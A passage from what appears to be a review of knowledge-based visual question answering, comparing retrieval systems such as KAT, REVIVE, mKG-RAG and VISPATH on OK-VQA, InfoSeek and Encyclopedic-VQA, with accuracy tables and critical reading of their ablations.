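The RAVQA systems scored about 88% when only the wording changed, but about 69% when the question stayed the same and the image and answer changed. RAVQA can write any answer, so a fixed answer list did not cause the lower score. Lin and colleagues suggest that the systems had learned to associate certain wordings with common answers. RAVQA with retrieval also did worse on variants whose answers were rare in FVQA, which fits this explanation.

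### Looking up words in the picture

The answer to a question about a sign or a label can be a word that is written in the picture but was never included in training. In *EKTVQA*, Dey, Valveny and Harit (2022) tested whether looking up such words would help. When asked for the brand of an old computer in a picture showing the word "commodore", their base model answered "apple", a brand that had probably appeared often in its training questions about computers. Given a description of Commodore as a home computer manufacturer, the system answered correctly.

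A text-recognition program finds the words in the image, and EKTVQA looks up each one in Google's knowledge base and retrieves up to four possible meanings. It chooses the meaning that best fits the question, the objects and the other words in the image. A transformer then combines the descriptions of the chosen meanings with the image and question, and builds the answer from a fixed vocabulary and the words in the image. The lookup returned usable descriptions for about 30% of the words found in the TextVQA dataset.

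Dey and colleagues report these accuracies on TextVQA's validation questions:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No outside descriptions | 41.70 |
| Randomly chosen meanings | 42.89 |
| Chosen meanings in training, none when answering | 43.12 |
| Chosen meanings in training and when answering | 44.26 |
| None in training, chosen meanings when answering | 39.36 |

Choosing the right meaning contributed at least 1.37 of the 2.56 points gained. The facts could have contributed more, because the random version chose among the listed meanings of the same word. Words with an entry had only 2.29 meanings on average, so the random choice must often have been right. As with KRISP, over half of the gain remained when the trained model answered without the descriptions. Adding descriptions to a model that had not been trained with them reduced its accuracy, so the model has to learn how to use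 them. The gain was smaller on a second dataset, ST-VQA, where randomly chosen meanings did not help.

Dey and colleagues also concluded that outside knowledge reduces bias towards common training answers, but their evidence is a handful of examples like the Commodore computer. They did not report accuracy separately for words that were common, rare or absent in training, which would have tested the claim directly. Some of the system's errors suggest the bias returns when the lookup finds nothing. In one case, the system read "worth" on a baseball bat, found no entry for that brand in the knowledge base, and answered "adidas".

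### Later results and current models

Better retrieval has raised accuracy on ZS-F-VQA. *Combining Knowledge Graph and LLMs for Enhanced Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (Tao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier system that focused on finding the right entities and relations in the graph. With all 500 candidate answers, it scored 49.04%, compared with 29.39% for the mask of Chen and colleagues. With only the new answers as candidates, it scored 59.39%. Since the system still relied on stored facts, these results suggest that the original mask often failed because it selected the wrong entity or relation.

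Tao and colleagues added a language model, OPT, which generates candidate answers from a caption of the image to supplement those from the graph. Their system scored 45.92% with all 500 candidates and 60.36% with only the new ones, so it is unclear whether the language model helped. Their table on the effect of one setting repeats the results of five other systems digit for digit, apparently through a copying error, so I would not put much weight on small differences in its figures.

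OPT is far weaker than current models, and tests of this kind on current vision-language models are scarce. Such tests are difficult because researchers can't withhold an answer like "dragonfly" from a model that has already learned the word from the web. Even if they leave it out of the final training on VQA questions, the model could still produce it from its earlier training. The test would still measure whether the final training had narrowed the model's answers. This is worth knowing because RAVQA's language model lost accuracy when a familiar question came with a new image, even though it could write any answer.

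## What a knowledge base adds to models that already hold many facts

The leading systems on OK-VQA used Wikipedia, ConceptNet or another outside source until researchers at Microsoft tried a large language model instead. In *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion weights, answer the questions from what it had learned in training. Their system, PICa, scored 48.0%, compared with 39.4% for MAVEx, the best earlier system in their comparison. PICa also leads the higher MAVEx score given in section 4, 40.28%, by almost eight points.

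### PICa: a caption and a language model

GPT-3 cannot take in images, so PICa turns the photograph into text. One network writes a caption, and a tagging service adds a list of labels. The prompt contains a short instruction, 16 solved questions from the OK-VQA training set, and then the new caption and question. In one example, the picture shows people with umbrellas in falling snow, and the question is what the warmest temperature is at which this weather can happen. The answer is "32 degrees", and GPT-3 has to get the freezing point from its weights.

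The full version of PICa uses CLIP to select solved questions that resemble the new one. It also runs several prompts with different examples and keeps the answer that GPT-3 assigns the highest probability.

With captions only and randomly chosen solved examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 17.5% with no examples to 32.4% with one and 42.0% with 16. Random examples will seldom contain the fact that a new question needs, so most of this rise probably came from showing GPT-3 what form the answers should take. OK-VQA scores answers by string match, so the 17.5% greatly understates what GPT-3 knew.

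Yang and colleagues also varied the description of the image. PICa still scored 30.1% with no description, about twice the 14.93% of the question-only network in section 4. Its score rose from 46.9% to 53.3% when five captions written by people replaced one written by a network. A better description of the image therefore added more than six points without any extra facts about the world.

PICa uses GPT-3, which was far larger than the networks in KRISP and MAVEx, so comparing the systems changes both the model and the source of facts. PICa's lead therefore doesn't show that knowledge bases had become useless. Measuring what a knowledge base adds requires a system that can use both the facts stored in the model and those in the knowledge base.

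### KAT and REVIVE: GPT-3 with Wikidata

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) built such a system in *KAT*. They started from a copy of Wikidata with about 96 million entities and kept 423,520 of them in eight classes, including tools, vehicles, animals and companies. Each entry contains only a name and a short description, such as "carbonated brown colored soft drink" for Coca-Cola. KAT does not use the relations between entries, so it cannot look up who founded a company or when.

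KAT cuts the photograph into overlapping windows, and CLIP finds the Wikidata entries whose text best matches each window. This search doesn't use the question. KAT keeps the 40 best matches. Separately, GPT-3 receives a caption and the question and generates an answer. KAT then gives GPT-3 the question and its answer followed by the words "This is because", and GPT-3 completes the sentence with an explanation. The language model T5 takes the question, the Wikidata entries, and GPT-3's answer and explanation, and generates the final answer.

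| Information given to T5 | Accuracy on OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 18.56 |
| Question and Wikidata entries | 44.25 |
| Question and GPT-3's output | 49.72 |
| All three | 53.09 |

Adding Wikidata to GPT-3 raised the score by 3.37 points, less than the 8.84 points gained by adding GPT-3 to Wikidata. Three trained copies of the full system, which uses both, scored 54.41% when their answers were combined by vote.

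With Wikidata alone, T5 scored 44.25%, which beats KRISP and MAVEx and is almost 26 points above its score with only the question. That gain combines recognition with knowledge, so it doesn't measure the value of the added knowledge by itself. T5 received no image features in that version, and the retrieved entries were its only information about the photograph. An entry for "golden retriever" both identifies the dog in the picture and describes the breed.

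Adding Wikidata to GPT-3 raised scores by 10.4 points on geography, history, language and culture; 10.3 on brands, companies and products; and 9.5 on science and technology. The gain was only 3.2 points on plants and animals and 3.9 on objects, materials and clothing. Gui and colleagues retrained the single-source versions for this comparison, and the gains in nine of the 11 subjects exceed the overall gain of 3.37 points. The sizes of these gains therefore don't fit the main results well, and the order of the subjects is more informative. Subjects with many specific names seem to have gained most, although plants and animals are an exception.

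Lin, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *REVIVE*, objected that KAT neglected the image. Their system uses an object detector to find 36 regions in the photograph, searches KAT's Wikidata subset for entries that match each region, and gives the final model image features as well as text. They added the parts one at a time:

| Part added | Accuracy on OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's answers and explanations | 51.2 |
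| Region labels in GPT-3's prompt | 52.4 |
| Wikidata entries, found without using the regions | 52.9 |
| Wikidata entries matched to each region | 54.0 |
| Image features of the regions | 55.4 |
| Caption in the final model's input | 55.9 |
| Region labels in the final model's input | 56.6 |

Wikidata accounts for 1.6 of the 5.4 points gained, and better use of the image accounts for the other 3.8. Of the 1.6 points, 1.1 came from matching entries to image regions, which improved the linking but used the same facts.

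Wikidata added about half as much here as in KAT, probably because GPT-3 already had labels for the regions, and these overlap with the names in the entries. The later additions also overlap with those names, so removing Wikidata from the finished system might lower the score by less than 1.6 points. Lin and colleagues did not report that test, and neither paper reports a test with randomly chosen entries.

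### Putting triples in the prompt

KAT and REVIVE used names and descriptions, whereas Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Find The Gap*, tested full triples from DBpedia, ConceptNet and WebChild. They put the triples in the prompt of davinci-002, a language model of GPT-3's generation, which received a caption instead of the image. They also trained a small network on the same task.

The KRVQA dataset has 157,201 questions that a program wrote from templates. A one-step question depends on one triple and a two-step question on two. For example, one two-step question asks how the people in an image are related to the object that was introduced in 1948. The knowledge base records that the frisbee was introduced in 1948, and the image shows people trying to catch one, so the answer is "try to catch".

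The facts about each image came from Visual Genome's scene graphs. A trained retriever ranked a correct triple first for 59.10% of questions when searching the knowledge base and for 60.00% when searching the scene graph. Retrieval by text similarity, without that training, did so for 17.5% and 27.12%, respectively. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both answering models. "Correct" means the researchers supplied the right triples, as an oracle experiment.

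| Triples supplied | Language model | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.80 | 15.36 |
| Retrieved from the knowledge base | 21.60 | 22.28 |
| Retrieved from the scene graph | 37.40 | 38.31 |
| Retrieved from both | 40.50 | 44.36 |
| Correct, knowledge base only | 36.60 | 38.98 |
| Correct, scene graph only | 58.60 | 67.06 |
| Correct, both | 87.90 | 89.48 |

For the language model, retrieved knowledge-base triples added 1.8 points on their own and 3.1 on top of the scene graph, while correct triples added 16.8 and 29.3. The knowledge base held far more useful information than the retriever delivered. Part of the gap arises because retrieval errors compound across the two sources. If a question needs one triple from each and the errors are independent, both correct triples rank first only 0.591 × 0.600 ≈ 35% of the time.

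However, the gain from correct triples overstates how much davinci-002 didn't know. The templates take their answers from the triples, so the correct triple supplies the expected wording as well as the fact. Without the triple, a model that knew what people do with a frisbee might answer "throw it" and get no credit.

With correct triples, the language model answered 98.09% of the one-step questions and 80.68% of the two-step ones. The trained network was steadier, at 90.46% and 88.57%. Finding an answer inside one triple is close to copying, while a two-step question requires the model to notice that two triples share an entity. With retrieved triples, the language model scored 43.82% on one-step questions and 37.67% on two-step ones. (The network's figures for this setting are both below its overall score, which is impossible, so they must contain an error.)

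These results come from an old model that answered immediately. Better reasoning should narrow the gap between one and two steps, but it can't make up for a missing triple unless the model already knows the fact.

### Facts a model recalls from a name but not from a picture

To answer even a simple question about a pictured thing, a vision-language model must first identify the thing and then recall a fact about it. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, each on 1,000 questions about things it had already identified correctly. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with how accurately either the language model it was built from or the model itself answered when the question named the thing instead of showing it.

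Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the picture than with the name. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19% with the picture, while its language model scored 30% with the name. The corresponding scores were 56% and 68% for Pixtral Large, and 73% and 77% for GPT-4o.

The cause seems to be that these networks identify the pictured thing only after the signal has passed the layers that recall facts. A language model recalls facts in its early layers, at the place in the text where the name occurs, but in the LLaVA models the identity of the pictured thing became clear only in the middle and late layers. When Venhoff and colleagues copied the early-layer output of the text model into three LLaVA models, they recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they copied it to random positions.

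Asking the models to reason step by step before answering also helped, raising Pixtral Large from 56% to 71% and GPT-4o from 73% to 79%. GPT-4o also scored 79% with the same instruction when given the name. Models can therefore correct some errors that look like missing facts without a knowledge base, by writing down the name first.

### OK-VQA in 2026

It is unclear which systems now lead OK-VQA and its successor, A-OKVQA, and whether any of them still use ConceptNet or DBpedia. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes A-OKVQA as larger and more varied than OK-VQA. REVIVE's best score, 58.0% from a vote among three copies of the model, dates from 2022 and is unlikely to be the current record.

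Recent papers are a poor guide because many test small models or use their own version of the data. The 2026 system with structured context in section 4 reached 49.0%, well below REVIVE. Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report 39.4% in *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering*, the same figure that Yang and colleagues list for MAVEx. The two results are not comparable because Saha's team kept only questions whose answer is among the 500 most frequent, made their own split of the data and required an exact match.

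Saha and colleagues get their facts from the language model Llama 3.3, where an earlier system would have queried ConceptNet. Llama lists the facts that a question needs and the things in the picture to concentrate on. This raised a small model's accuracy from 29.4% to 39.4%. They did not test the facts separately from the list of things to look at, so the facts may have contributed only part of the gain. For example, when asked what pattern is on the zebras in a picture, the unaided model answered "zebra" and the guided one answered "stripe", which could come from better attention to the question.

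Among systems tested with and without retrieval, the benefit of retrieval on OK-VQA has shrunk, from 5.1 points for MAVEx to 3.4 for KAT, 1.6 for REVIVE and 1.5 for the 2026 system with structured context. The trend is only suggestive, because the systems differ in many ways, and MAVEx and the 2026 system also retrieved text passages. It is consistent with larger models already holding most of the everyday facts needed to answer OK-VQA questions. None of these studies tested a leading 2026 vision-language model with and without ConceptNet or DBpedia triples. The effect on everyday questions would probably be small, and irrelevant triples could make it negative.

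Scoring by string match also makes gains of one or two points hard to interpret. One of REVIVE's listed failures is the answer "cabin", which Lin and colleagues considered reasonable but no annotator had written.

### How many visual facts models hold

Newer tests ask for specific facts and use a language model to judge the answers, which avoids most of the trouble with wording. *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models without lookup on 2,025 factual questions in English and Chinese. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 52.8% correctly, and GPT-4o answered 47.2%. On *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered just over 60% of all questions correctly and just over 30% of a harder subset.

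SimpleVQA then tested models on 569 difficult questions after telling them what each picture showed. GPT-4o's score rose from 56.24% to 61.69%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 51.67% to 64.15%, and InternVL2.5-78B's from 55.36% to 69.95%. Identifying the subject removed between 12% and 33% of the errors. The share was nearly two thirds in the test by Min and colleagues in section 2, but their models were newer and reasoned before answering. Lookup could help with the remaining errors.

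Shbita, Li and Gentile (2026), in *WikiVQABench*, wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikidata triples, such as which city a pictured temple is in. Their dataset has 344 images, and human reviewers checked that each question needed outside knowledge. Fifteen models of up to 90 billion parameters scored between 24.7% and 75.6%. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest should score

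accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, the best model could answer about 67% of the questions without guessing, and the worst could answer none. The true figure for the best model may be lower, since a model can often rule out some options and guess among the rest. All of these facts came from Wikidata, so a system could have looked up any of them by finding the right entry. The questions leave out relations that occurred fewer than ten times in a large sample of Wikidata, so they are probably easier than questions about randomly selected Wikidata facts.

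### Common and rare things

Leading models of early 2026 still failed to name many of the things shown in *WorldVQA*, a test by Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026). Its 3,500 questions ask for the exact name of something, such as a species, landmark or phone model, so "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, Kimi K2.5 scored 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 28.0%.

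These percentages don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers discarded every question that five screening models all answered correctly and some of the other easy ones. Newer models have appeared since. The relation between a question's difficulty and the rarity of the name it involves is more useful. Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions by how many of the screening models answered them correctly, then checked how common each name was in a vocabulary used to collect images and captions from the web. The questions most models got right were concentrated among the most common names, and the names grew rarer as the questions got harder.

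The models rarely expressed low confidence when they were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of at least 95% for more than 85% of its answers, but fewer than half were correct. A system that looks things up only when the model's stated confidence is low would therefore miss most of the cases where a lookup is needed.

Systems with retrieval also do worse on rare entities. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* groups its ViQuAE results by the monthly views of each entity's Wikipedia page. Its own retrieval system answered 74.3% of the questions about entities with more than 10,000 views, and 41.2% of those about entities with fewer than 100. A second retrieval system fell from 71.1% to 40.3%. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* attributes the decline to gaps in the collection, because both systems show it. But rare entities are also harder to recognise, which would affect both systems in the same way.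 Without scores for a model that has no retrieval, these results can't show whether retrieval helps more with rare entities than with common ones.

A knowledge base now seems more useful for rare, precise facts than for everyday knowledge. GPT-3 alone outscored the systems that used ConceptNet, and better image descriptions then improved results more than Wikidata did. But models often fail to produce rare facts, such as a species' family or the town where a minor ruin stands, even when told what the picture shows. This favours Wikidata and DBpedia over ConceptNet, provided that the entry exists and the system can find it from a photograph.

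## Tests on rare and unseen people, places and species

In early 2023, PaLI, a vision-language model that doesn't look anything up, had the best score on OK-VQA, 64.5%. Because of that score, Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2023) tested PaLI on the new dataset they introduced in *Encyclopedic VQA*, which covers particular species and landmarks. PaLI scored 13.0%. The drop helps explain why research on lookup moved from everyday objects to named entities, such as one species of pine or one lighthouse.

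### Why researchers left everyday objects

In *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that people could answer 70.8% of 500 sampled OK-VQA questions without a search engine, but only 4.4% of the questions in their own dataset, InfoSeek. One OK-VQA question shows a church and asks on which days someone would most commonly go there. Anyone who can tell that the building is a church can answer "Sunday". The equivalent InfoSeek questions ask who designed the church and when, so a system has to recognise it as the Dominus Flevit Church.

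KVQA, from 2019, is an earlier dataset that tests knowledge of named entities. It has about 183,000 questions on 25,000 images, and its 18,880 entities are all people, linked to Wikidata. Many questions need more than one Wikidata triple to answer. A system for KVQA depends on face recognition, so its score doesn't indicate how well it would handle places or species. The questions are also repetitive, with about 12,800 distinct pairs of adjacent words, compared with 257,900 in Encyclopedic-VQA, which has only a fifth more questions.

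ViQuAE covers more kinds of entity, but the wording of its questions often reveals the answer. For example, readers can tell without the image who betrayed "him" for 30 pieces of silver. PaLM, a language model that received no images, scored 31.5% on ViQuAE, while the best retrieval system at the time scored 22.1% with the images. Because some questions don't depend on recognition, the ViQuAE results in sections 2 and 6 may understate how often failed recognition leads to a wrong answer.

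### InfoSeek: questions made from Wikidata triples

Most of InfoSeek comes from Wikidata. Annotators wrote one or two question templates for each of 300 relations, with a gap for a general word such as "building" or "car", so the question never names the entity. A program filled the templates from Wikidata triples and kept a question only if its answer also appeared in the entity's Wikipedia article. This produced 1.35 million examples about 11,481 entities. People also wrote 8,900 questions about 806 entities. Before writing, they saw pictures, a short description and the headings of the Wikipedia article, but not the answers.

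The test questions fall into two groups. "Unseen question" covers new facts about entities that occur in the training data, and "unseen entity" covers entities that don't occur there. If a system scores a on one group and b on the other, its overall score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the lower of the two.

Chen and colleagues compared PaLI-X, a larger version of PaLI trained on InfoSeek's examples, with two systems that first identify the entity. Both use CLIP to search 100,000 Wikipedia entries for the best matches to the photograph and question. One system then gives PaLM the entity's name, and PaLM answers from what it learned in training. The other uses FiD, a much smaller model, to answer from passages in the five best-matching articles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

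| System | Generated questions | Human-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| PaLI-X, no lookup | 22.1 | 10.8 |
| CLIP, then PaLM from memory | 20.1 | 15.2 |
| CLIP, then FiD with Wikipedia | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| Correct entity supplied, then FiD with Wikipedia | 52.0 | 45.6 |

CLIP identified the right entity only 22.2% of the time. Supplying the correct entity raised FiD's accuracy on generated questions by 32.7 points, eliminating about two fifths of its errors. Since the entity was then correct, the remaining errors must come from choosing passages, reading them, or wording the answer. A stronger reader than FiD would probably remove some of them.

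Lookup helped most with dates and quantities. On new questions about familiar entities, FiD beat PaLI-X on dates (12.3% against 7.7%) and on quantities such as heights (23.4% against 16.1%). PaLI-X did better on the rest (30.0% against 23.9%). Many of those questions ask for less specific facts, such as the continent a building is on, which a model can often guess from the architecture or landscape without identifying the building.

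### Encyclopedic-VQA: dividing the errors

Encyclopedic-VQA has 221,000 question-answer pairs about 16,700 species and landmarks. The species come from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and the landmarks from a Google dataset. Each pair comes with up to five photographs, for a total of just over a million examples. The training and test sets share no photographs. In the test set, about two thirds of the questions, half of the answers and 17% of the species and landmarks don't occur in training.

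The knowledge base consists of two million Wikipedia articles instead of triples, and the dataset marks the section that supports each answer. Mensink and colleagues could therefore supply the subject's name, the article or the section separately to measure how much each one helped. PaLI received the photograph, while PaLM and GPT-3 received only text. In the realistic version of the test, Google Lens, an image search service, identified the subject of the photograph. A scoring program accepted answers with the same meaning as the reference, so the percentages depend less on wording than they would with string matching.

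| Information supplied | PaLI | PaLM | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (PaLI also sees the image) | 13.0 | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Correct name | 16.7 | 31.0 | 26.9 |
| Article found with Lens | 21.4 | 48.0 | 44.9 |
| Section found with Lens | 28.1 | 48.8 | 44.6 |
| Correct article | 29.7 | 78.4 | 77.4 |
| Correct section | 48.8 | 87.0 | 82.1 |

On questions that need only one article, giving PaLM the subject's correct name raised its accuracy by 11.3 points, and giving it the article added a further 47.4. Narrowing the article down to the right section added 8.6, leaving 13.0 points of error. PaLM therefore failed mostly because it couldn't produce the fact even when given the subject's name. The name removed only 14% of its errors, a far smaller share than in the test by Min and colleagues, perhaps partly because ViQuAE's trivia questions ask for better-known facts.

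With a real search, the wrong article became the main problem. Lens led to the correct article for 47.4% of the questions. PaLM answered 77.7% of those correctly, but only 21.2% of the others. For every 100 questions, PaLM therefore gave about 52 wrong answers, and about 41 of them followed a wrong article. Once the system had the right article, it nearly always found the right section.

PaLI gained much less than the other two models from the same articles. Even when given the correct section, it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A lookup system needs a model that is good at finding answers in text, and in 2023 the best models for this couldn't process images.

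### One question, with the right tree and the wrong one

One of the photographs in Encyclopedic-VQA shows a stone pine, *Pinus pinea*, and the question is which city the tree is a symbol of. The answer is Rome, and PaLI got it wrong. A system with lookup would go through these steps:

1. Recognition: an image search compares the photograph with labelled pictures and returns "Pinus pinea".
2. Linking: the system matches this name to the Wikipedia article on the stone pine.
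3. Lookup: PaLM checks each section of the article for an answer and picks the one that mentions Rome.
4. Answer: PaLM reads that section with the question and writes "Rome".

Now suppose the image search returns the Aleppo pine, another Mediterranean species. Linking still succeeds, because the Aleppo pine has an article too, but that article probably doesn't describe the tree as the symbol of any city. The model might return no answer, guess from memory, or answer "Aleppo", since the answer should be a city and the article repeats that name throughout. A user who checked the source would find an accurate article about a pine and might not notice the mistake.

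How much a wrong identification matters depends on the question. If someone asks for the tree's genus, the wrong species can still lead to the right answer, *Pinus*. Such cases account for some of the 21.2% of questions that PaLM answered correctly with the wrong article, but probably not many, because PaLM answered 19.7% correctly with no article.

Triples can give some protection against misidentified species. If the knowledge base has no "symbol of" relation for the Aleppo pine, a query for it returns nothing, and the system can try its second guess at the species. A language model given a whole article about the wrong species gets no empty result to signal a possible mistake.

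### Retrieving from a graph of text and image regions

Newer systems search graphs that contain pictures as well as facts. Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *mKG-RAG*, build theirs from Wikipedia, because existing graphs with images mostly cover common things. The building happens once, before anyone asks a question:

1. A vision-language model reads each part of an article and lists the entities in it and the relations between them, with a short description of each.
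2. A second program finds the objects in the article's images and how they relate, for instance that a bird is on a branch.
3. The vision-language model decides which image regions show which entities or relations from the text, and attaches them.
4. The pieces from one article are merged into a single graph.

When a question arrives, a network called the QM-Retriever turns the photograph and question together into one list of numbers and finds the ten articles with the most similar lists. The system joins the graphs of these articles and picks the ten entities and relations that best match the photograph and question. It then adds any of their immediate neighbours in the graph that are similar enough to the query. An answering model receives the selected entities and relations, the text they came from, the photograph and the question.

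The QM-Retriever was trained on 221,000 questions paired with the text and images that answer them. It ranks the correct article first for 49.7% of InfoSeek questions, where it searches 100,000 articles, but for only 18.9% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions, where it searches two million. The correct article is among the first ten for 78.0% of InfoSeek questions and 46.2% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. The graph stage therefore does not receive the correct article for more than half of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions.

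Without lookup, the answering model, LLaVA-MORE, scored 16.0% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 8.6% on InfoSeek. With the graph, it scored 26.1% and 32.1%, and further training on the two datasets raised those scores to 36.3% and 40.5%.

### Graphs against plain text

To test whether the graph mattered, Yuan and colleagues replaced parts of the trained system one at a time. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Version | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
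|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36.3 | 40.5 |
| No neighbours added | 35.0 | 40.1 |
| CLIP image search chooses the articles | 31.6 | 38.4 |
| Plain text passages instead of the graph | 28.2 | 33.0 |
| Graph searched with text only | 34.9 | 29.1 |

Replacing the graph with plain passages lowered scores by about eight points, but much of that drop may come from no longer searching with the picture. The full system compared the photograph itself with image regions in the graph, whereas the passage version chose its text using only the question and a caption of the image. The last row is a fairer comparison because the search there also used only the question and a caption. In that test, the graph scored 6.7 points higher than passages on Encyclopedic-VQA and 3.9 points lower on InfoSeek.

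The links between entities added little. Without neighbouring entities, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on one dataset and 0.4 on the other. The graph seems to help mainly by breaking long articles into short descriptions that are easier to search.

The advantage also shrinks against EchoSight, a better text system that finds articles by image search and then re-ranks their passages. Without extra training, mKG-RAG beat the better version of EchoSight on each dataset, by 1.2 points on Encyclopedic-VQA and 1.7 on InfoSeek.

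Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MG²-RAG*, found similar margins, 0.54 and 2.18 points, with a different kind of graph. Their system uses the graph only to decide which passages to read. It first gives each passage, image and entity a relevance score based on its similarity to the query, and then spreads these scores along the links:

r′ = αWr + (1 − α)r₀

r₀ is the list of starting scores, r is the current list and r′ is the next one. W contains the links, scaled so that each item divides its score among its neighbours, and α sets how much of the score spreads. The system repeats the update until the scores settle, then passes the top passages to the answering model. On a reduced collection of 5,000 articles, spreading the scores raised the share of questions with the correct source in first place from 25.5% to 57.8%. Answer accuracy rose less, from 54.69% to 60.24%, presumably because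 the correct source was usually already among the first five.

Encyclopedic-VQA scores from the two papers are not comparable. Both report 30.4% on InfoSeek for the same version of EchoSight, but one reports 21.7% on Encyclopedic-VQA and the other 47.23%. Differences in the test questions or the article collection could explain the gap.

How a system searches a knowledge graph may matter more than whether it has one. In *MMKG-R1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an answering model scored 29.79% with plain passages on a set of questions about text, tables and images. With a graph of the same material, it scored from 29.58% to 40.83%, depending on the search method.

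### Seen and unseen entities

Comparing InfoSeek's two groups of test questions can show whether lookup helps more with unseen entities. The table gives accuracy in per cent. LLaVA-MORE used mKG-RAG for lookup, and the other models used MG²-RAG. None of the answering models was trained on InfoSeek.

| Model | Seen entities: alone | Seen: with lookup | Unseen entities: alone | Unseen: with lookup |
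|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 9.0 | 32.9 | 8.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.8 | 35.8 | 24.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20.3 | 37.4 | 16.8 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 40.2 | 26.5 | 38.5 |

Lookup raised the two weaker models' scores on seen and unseen entities by similar amounts, but it narrowed the gap for the two stronger models. GPT-5.2 gained 7.5 points on seen entities and 11.9 on unseen ones, which cut the difference from 6.1 points to 1.7. Qwen3.5-27B ended up slightly better on unseen entities than on seen ones.

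However, "seen" means that an entity occurs in InfoSeek's training data, which these models had not used, so both groups should have been equally new to them in that respect. GPT-5.2's initial gap must have another cause, such as rarer entities in the unseen group. The table therefore shows that lookup helped strong models most where they were weakest, but not that it makes up for missing training examples.

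The further training of mKG-RAG is better evidence on that point. It raised accuracy by 8.5 points on seen entities and 8.3 on unseen ones. If the system had mostly memorised facts about the training entities, the gain on seen entities should have been much larger than the gain on unseen ones. It seems to have learned how to use retrieved material, which supports the argument in section 2 that a network can learn to look things up without learning each fact.

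The results also suggest that retrieval limits how accurate a model can be with lookup. On InfoSeek as a whole, GPT-5.2 led Qwen3.5-27B by 11 points without lookup, but by only 1.4 points with it (39.3% against 37.9%). Lookup still raised GPT-5.2's score by ten points on InfoSeek and by 20 on Encyclopedic-VQA (from 40.3% to 60.3%), so even a strong model of early 2026 lacked many of these facts or couldn't recall them.

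For rare entities, however, a model with lookup can do worse than one answering from memory. The retrieval results for rare entities in section 6 did not include a model without lookup for comparison. On InfoSeek, Chen and colleagues found that their lookup systems scored far higher than PaLI-17B, which had no lookup, on the most viewed entities but far lower on the least viewed, especially in geography. When CLIP can't identify an obscure castle, the lookup system retrieves text about a different one, while PaLI can still guess the country from how the place looks. This result goes against the common assumption that lookup helps most with the rarest entities, though the systems date from 2023 and better recognition could reverse it.

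### Finding the right triple

In *MKG-RAG-BENCH*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval of individual triples instead of whole articles. They hid one part of a triple, had GPT-5 write a question about the missing part, and checked whether various search methods could find the triple. The triples come from two knowledge graphs, one covering general knowledge (25,517 triples) and the other medicine (18,468).

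For general questions in text only, the best method found 61.4% of the correct triples within its first five results. It did about as well when a picture replaced the entity's name, finding 64.1%, while a search that ignored the pictures found only 6.2%. However, the pictures in the questions were altered copies of pictures in the graph. Matching a copy is much easier than recognising a new photograph of the same entity, so the score with pictures would be lower for real users.

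Medical images were far harder. The best method found 8.6% of the correct triples for questions with an image, compared with 47.4% for text-only questions. All these methods used CLIP, and general-purpose networks like it produce similar representations for scans of different conditions.

GPT-5 then answered the questions with five triples in its prompt. On the general graph, exact matches rose from 5.04% without triples to 16.76% with the best search method. Random triples gave 8.99%. Wang and colleagues took the result for random triples as a sign that GPT-5 can use relevant triples that turn up by chance, but random selection found the correct triple only about once in 10,000 tries. The random triples must have helped in some other way, most likely by showing GPT-5 how short the expected answers were.

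This makes the random triples a useful control, like the random links in KRISP. About a third of the gain came without the right facts, and the rest depended on them. When any answer containing the reference counted as correct, the figures were 16.50%, 18.76% and 31.77%, and random triples accounted for only 15% of the gain. This smaller share is what one would expect if random triples mainly taught the format.

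The graph contains the answers to all of these questions. When the same researchers used the medical graph on two existing medical VQA datasets, every retrieval method lowered the scores. They blamed missing facts and distracting triples.

### Questions that need several steps

Some questions in Encyclopedic-VQA require information from two articles. PaLM with Lens scored 22.8% on these, less than half its score on questions that require only one. mKG-RAG scored 38.4% on one-article questions and 26.7% on two-article questions. It retrieves everything at once, so it cannot read the first fact before searching for the second.

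*VISPATH* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches step by step. Given a photograph of a museum and a question about where its architect was born, the system first identifies the Government Museum in Chandigarh. It then follows the relation "architect" to Le Corbusier and "place of birth" to La Chaux-de-Fonds. At each step, a vision-language model uses the picture and the path so far to describe what to look for next. The system keeps the three most promising paths, so one bad choice doesn't necessarily end the search.

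The researchers tested it on 2,000 questions made from paths in Wikidata. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 answered without the graph. PoG, an earlier graph-search method that can't use images, received the correct starting entity.

| System | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 50.1 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| PoG with GPT-4o | 55.2 | 36.7 | 25.3 |
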